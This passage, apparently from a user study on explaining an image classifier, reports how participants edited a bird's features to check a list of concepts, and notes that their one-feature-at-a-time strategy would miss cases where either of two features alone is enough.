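Still, editing helped people check their interpretations. Sixteen participants found the static list of concepts confusing, and six people came to read it more accurately by editing the bird and watching what happened to the list.

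Six menus with two options each give 64 possible birds, more than anyone could try in the two minutes available. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one feature at a time and put it back before trying the next. This is a sensible way to isolate a cause, but it would miss cases like the dog's eyes, where either feature alone is enough.
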